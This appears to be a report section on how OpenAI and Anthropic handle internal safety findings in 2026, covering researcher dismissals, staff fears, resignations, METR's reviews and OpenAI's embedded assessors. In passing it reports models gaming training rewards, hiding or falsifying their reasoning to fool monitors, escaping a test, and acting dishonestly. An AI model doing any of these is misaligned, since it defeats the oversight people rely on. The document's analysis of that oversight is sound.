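Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The three replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Chan (2026) gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

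Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with the nonprofit METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI denies this and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

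An outsider cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. They might have broken a reasonable rule, since details of how a model escaped from a test could help someone repeat the escape. OpenAI might also have enforced that rule more strictly against people it found inconvenient. Both could be true, and even an employment tribunal with all the documents might find the case hard to decide.

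The researchers warned that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety. A tester who has read about the case may now ask a lawyer before answering an outside reviewer's question, or may not answer it at all. That would happen even if the dismissals were fully justified, unless OpenAI explained what the three had done wrong clearly enough for others to know what was allowed.

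These researchers needed secure jobs and clear permission to talk to outside testers, protections that a veto over releases would not have given them. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company, and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale even though tests had shown they were harder to monitor in some respects. At least one of the researchers was therefore working on a danger that OpenAI had acknowledged but had not considered a reason to delay release.

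### Afraid of models that are not for sale

The broadest account from inside the labs is an Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe their labs can safely release the most capable internal models. Some think the problem is solvable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

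The sources said that training by trial and reward teaches a model to get high scores, sometimes by cheating, and that more capable models cheat better. They also said that researchers used to rely on reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide it or write a false version to satisfy the monitors. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

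Employees with direct knowledge of the risks also told Mills that they feared executives would put profits first, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. That fear was mostly about decisions executives had not yet made, so it shows that trust was low in November 2026 but doesn't document warnings that executives had ignored. The article mentions no vote or survey, so readers can't tell what share of employees "many" means.

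OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had accepted delays in the early training of a recent model for the sake of security. The spokesperson also made a good objection to some employees' proposal that labs keep the most capable models for internal use only: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An internal model can still attack other companies' computers, as the Hugging Face incident showed, and a lab that stops releasing models may be tempted to use them more heavily itself.

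The complaints point to several causes. The last column is an inference about how much a right to stop a model would help with each.

| Who complained | What they mainly blamed | What a right to stop a model would add |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and ethics staff in the interview studies | Too little time, money and attention | Product teams would plan for the tests, but some staff would need better training to use the right well |
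| Jacob Coxon | Competition between labs | One lab could stop, if it accepted falling behind |
| David Robinson | Speed and a culture of trial and error | More time before launches, unless safety staff had adopted the same culture |
| The three dismissed researchers | Corporate interests, and punishment for acting on safety | Little, since they needed protection and access to outsiders |
| Employees who spoke to Axios | Executives who may choose profit, and technical problems nobody has solved | It could block a release, but would not make the model controllable |

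None of them complained mainly about lacking a veto. This is only weak evidence against the idea that formal authority is the main problem, because people describe what they notice. A tester who has four days to examine a model notices the rush, but she may not think about the rule that lets someone else set the date. If she had the right to delay the launch by a month, she would have much less to complain about. Complaints about speed and culture may therefore stem from a lack of authority, even when staff don't mention it.

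### Whether to leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Many people who share his worries have stayed at these companies.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is the most prominent example. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. According to paddo, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction this decade at over 10%. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he considers current models low-risk. These two views make it easier to understand why he stays. If the danger lies mostly in later models, there is still time to do the research that might make them safe, and a lab is the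 easiest place to do it.

There are several arguments for leaving. Employing well-known safety researchers makes a lab look responsible, and if the lab ignores their findings, they mainly help its reputation. This fits Meyer and Rowan's theory. People who leave can also speak more freely, and Coxon probably influenced the public debate more in one evening than in three years of work. When people like him who build models leave, the lab may also build them more slowly.

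That last argument is much weaker for people who test models or look for ways to control them. If they leave, the lab may release the same model on the same day with less testing. Internal researchers found the dishonesty in GPT-6.1 Astra, which nobody outside OpenAI could have found before launch without access to the model. The lab can also replace those who leave with people who worry less. Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) how the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, so it loses the people most likely to complain.

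Hirschman also thought that complaints have more force when the person complaining could leave, which fits what Curi reports about scarce researchers. But a researcher can resign only once, and the threat has little effect if the lab could replace them in a month. A hundred researchers would have far more influence if they agreed to leave together than if they left separately. The employees' open letter on slowing development shows that some coordination is possible, although signing a letter is much easier than giving up a job.

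The choice to stay or leave also depends on whether a lab acts on its safety team's findings. A researcher whose reports regularly change releases would give up more influence by leaving than one whose reports are ignored. Even at the same lab, a cyberattack specialist whose results can trigger a threshold in the safety framework has a better reason to stay than a colleague who studies a danger the framework does not mention.

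### Shares and secrets

People who resign publicly are not a random sample of safety staff. Satisfied staff rarely write essays about their satisfaction, and people who leave quietly for better-paid jobs do not make the news. Two public resignations therefore do not show that most safety staff feel ignored.

The silence of those who stay is not much more informative. Many own shares in their employer. Anthropic has listed on the stock market and OpenAI has been preparing to, so a convincing public warning could cost an employee a lot of money. Staff must also keep company information confidential, and after the three dismissals they have good reason to interpret that duty broadly. Someone who watched an executive reject a strong finding usually cannot describe it without revealing something about an unreleased model. This may be why so much public criticism is about culture and speed, which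 employees can discuss without revealing secrets.

Some statements are easier to believe because the speaker gives something up to make them. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares. Unlike the free messages in the economists' model of advice, his warning probably cost him a lot. That is good evidence that he meant it, but not that he was right, since people can make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

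Agreement between people with different interests is more useful evidence. Coxon, who gave up his shares, Hubinger, who stayed, and Amodei, who runs the company, all said in September that AI development was moving too fast or too recklessly. Coxon probably wasn't talking about danger to make AI products seem powerful, as sceptics suspect AI companies of doing. So the general warning has reached the top of at least one lab, where people say they believe it.

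Resignations and anonymous interviews are poor ways to learn what happens to particular findings. An outside researcher could learn more by anonymously surveying everyone on a lab's safety teams, including those who are satisfied, about the last serious problem they reported. The questions would cover who read the report, how long the answer took, and what the lab did differently afterwards.

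## Independent reviews of how labs handle safety findings

A survey like that would need the lab's permission, and so would almost any other outside check on what happens to a safety finding. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access than before, letting them read confidential reports and, later in the year, work in the labs' offices. The evaluators have learned a good deal about how reliable the labs' findings are, but much less about whether executives act on them.

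### METR reads Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gave several reasons for thinking that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The company considered its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. It also thought severe hidden misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely. Even if a model were misaligned in this way, the company thought its safeguards were at least somewhat likely to prevent the worst outcomes.

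Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes checked this argument for the nonprofit METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also drew on other internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the 2026 review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after the company read the draft.

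The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk in July 2026 was low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. Limited abilities would stop keeping the risk low if the models became capable enough. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

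These doubts concern the first two of the five steps, detecting and interpreting. If they are correct, a veto for Anthropic's safety staff might have changed little in July, because the staff would have had no strong evidence against the models. Weak evidence would have mattered much more under a rule that a model must wait until someone has shown it to be safe. No lab would find it easy to show that. Ajeya Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

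The review does not establish how much influence the findings had inside Anthropic. A reviewer who received only the finished report could not tell if, for example, a first draft had called the monitoring weak and an executive had asked for gentler wording. The report itself also contains little about this. Its chapter on misalignment is more than 60 pages long, of which about one page describes how the company reviews a model before its own staff may use it, and about two cover Claude's review of the risk assessment.

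METR's criticism has affected at least one document. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to be strong evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The review may well have improved Anthropic's reasoning, but it was completed in May, too late to affect the release.

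### Evaluators move in

Anthropic has since let METR see far more. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six evaluators now work in the company's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's veto, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

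METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

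Redactions had mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Deeper access seems to require more trust from readers, because evaluators learn more secrets.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, had worried about this in September. She argues that the labs' claims about risk are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, so outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge how well the investigators had done their job. Without that check, a lab could choose friendly evaluators and few people would notice.

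METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a second opinion is valuable because a lab's executives have an interest in which side of a threshold a model falls on. But METR published the review almost four months after 15 July, and Anthropic is free to keep disagreeing.

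In the blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority there that the company can't revoke. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

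METR's published criticisms are evidence against the suspicion that it protects its friends, though it may still soften some criticism out of politeness. Nobody inside a lab has to follow METR's advice, so its power comes mainly from people reading what it publishes. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. An evaluator can therefore put pressure on a lab from outside, but this takes longer than a launch does.

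### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company.

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
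| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |

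Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms for an independent review. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its training is safe. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

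If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can also raise concerns with the committee directly. This is better than having to persuade the executives whose work is under review, although OpenAI's own board makes the final decision.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. This gap matters because internal deployment can be risky. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which usefully bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

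*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security hole, because attackers could use the published report. But it also means the public may not hear of some problems until OpenAI can describe them as solved.

Critics objected mainly to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. In her experience, employees "tell you what you're missing". Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx also complained that no assessor could read Slack, the staff messaging system.

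OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right that this is less than Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short, but is glad that OpenAI chose credible organisations without being forced to. Whether the access is enough depends on what an assessor wants to learn. METR mostly needs models, transcripts and computing power to test whether a monitor catches sabotage, and OpenAI is offering much of that. Finding out whether a manager ignored a tester's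 warning would require talking to the tester and probably reading the Slack messages.

### Seeing a model or seeing a decision

The assessors study models, tests and safeguards, mostly during training and internal use. None of the four assignments is to find out how OpenAI reached a release decision. Transluce's terms do not mention release decisions, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or the chief executive's reasons for accepting or rejecting them. The safety documents it can read may include the arguments staff made to management, but not necessarily management's replies.

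Apollo had asked for more than its pilot covers. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also pointed out that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model, for instance on how the company responds when a model does something worrying. But the four areas listed in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) all concern the models. Apollo will look at whether training encourages them to subvert control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

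Apollo might still hear about a decision in conversation. For example, a tester might tell the team that she asked for a two-week delay and an executive refused without reading her report. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a fair purpose, because an annoyed employee may be wrong about what the executive read. But conversations are the most likely source of evidence about ignored warnings, and the rule makes that evidence particularly hard to publish.

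The tester may also decide to say nothing. If OpenAI has not approved her as a contact, it will learn that she reached out before she has said anything important. She may remember Tomek Korbak's claim that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR.

METR's team at Anthropic is in a better position to follow a decision. Amodei originally proposed that embedded evaluators check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, and that they report incidents. With access similar to an employee's, they could in principle trace a warning from the tester who wrote it to the executive who answered it. METR's November publications covered the speed of research and the level of risk, so they do not yet show how well this would work.

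One term in Transluce's agreement could still affect OpenAI's decisions. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted report, which gives it an account that OpenAI's leadership did not write. Because the board can reverse leadership's decisions, an outside finding could change OpenAI's conduct, though indirectly.

### An auditor inside the company

An internal audit team could review a lab's decisions about safety findings. In large companies, internal auditors check whether the company's risk management works. They are employees but are independent of senior management and report to the board, usually to its audit committee. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposed that AI labs have such a team.

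Schuett uses the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing up responsibility for risk. The people who make and sell the product form the first line and are ultimately responsible for its risks. Specialists in the second line help, monitor and challenge them, which fairly describes a lab's safety function. Internal audit, the third line, takes no direct part in the company's main work and tells the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs. Outside assessors such as METR are even more independent.

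Suppose an internal auditor at a lab picks 20 serious safety findings from the past year and follows each one. Three reached the responsible executive only after launch. The executive accepted nine of the other 17 and refused eight. When the auditor checks the nine, she finds that engineers never switched on two of the safeguards. Without judging whether the refusals were wise, she can tell the board that some findings arrive late, that some decisions are never carried out, and how often the executive gives a reason for refusing. Very little of this information is public for any lab today.

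Schuett also thinks internal auditors could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. This would suit staff who are afraid to approach an outside assessor, because they could report a problem without taking confidential information out of the company.

Schuett acknowledges several good objections to internal audit. It slows work down because someone has to answer the auditor's questions, often testers who are already short of time. A lab can reduce this problem by auditing decisions after a launch, when nobody is waiting for the result. The audit would then come too late for that model but in time for later ones, which may be acceptable if the lab releases a new model every few weeks.

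Senior management can also capture internal auditors, who are employees and may hope for a better job elsewhere in the company. The usual protection is for the board to appoint the head of internal audit, set that person's pay and approve any dismissal. This depends on the board doing its job well, and some banks' boards may have encouraged risk before the financial crisis.

Finally, auditors have to be able to recognise bad practice. Someone trained in accounting can establish that a report arrived on 3 June and that nobody answered it, but judging whether the report's test for deception was sound takes a different expert, perhaps one from METR or Apollo. Outside specialists are therefore better at checking how a lab detects and interprets danger, and internal auditors are better at checking whether reports are delivered and acted on.

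The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. He calls internal audit an "obvious first step" that might not be enough.

Few labs have publicly taken that step for AI safety. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored received no points for internal audit, though a company can have auditors that its framework doesn't mention. Schuett notes that most listed companies have adopted the Three Lines Model, so Google's parent company and Meta very probably have internal auditors, and Anthropic has a reason to hire some now that it has listed. But auditors who check accounts and expense claims may never look at a safety report. Illinois will require independent audits from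 2028, but outsiders will carry those out.

### Independent reviewers and the company's plans

First-generation technology monitors in the 1970s wrote for research managers, and if the managers did nothing, nobody else found out. By contrast, Transluce can write to a board committee, and METR can write to the public.

Neither Transluce nor the committee has a role in OpenAI's planning, however, and researchers on technology management thought the early monitors lacked one too. The opponents in Rohrbeck and Gemünden's study of foresight sat in milestone meetings and could object while a project was still easy to change. Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI, examine the company's existing tests, and then write a report. The committee can ask leadership difficult questions about the report, but OpenAI may have released another model by then.

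Of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire comes closest to the third generation of technology intelligence. Its researchers work on training runs with OpenAI's staff, who are the main audience for its findings and intend to use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire therefore has the best chance of the four to change how OpenAI trains its models, but its independence is also the easiest to question.
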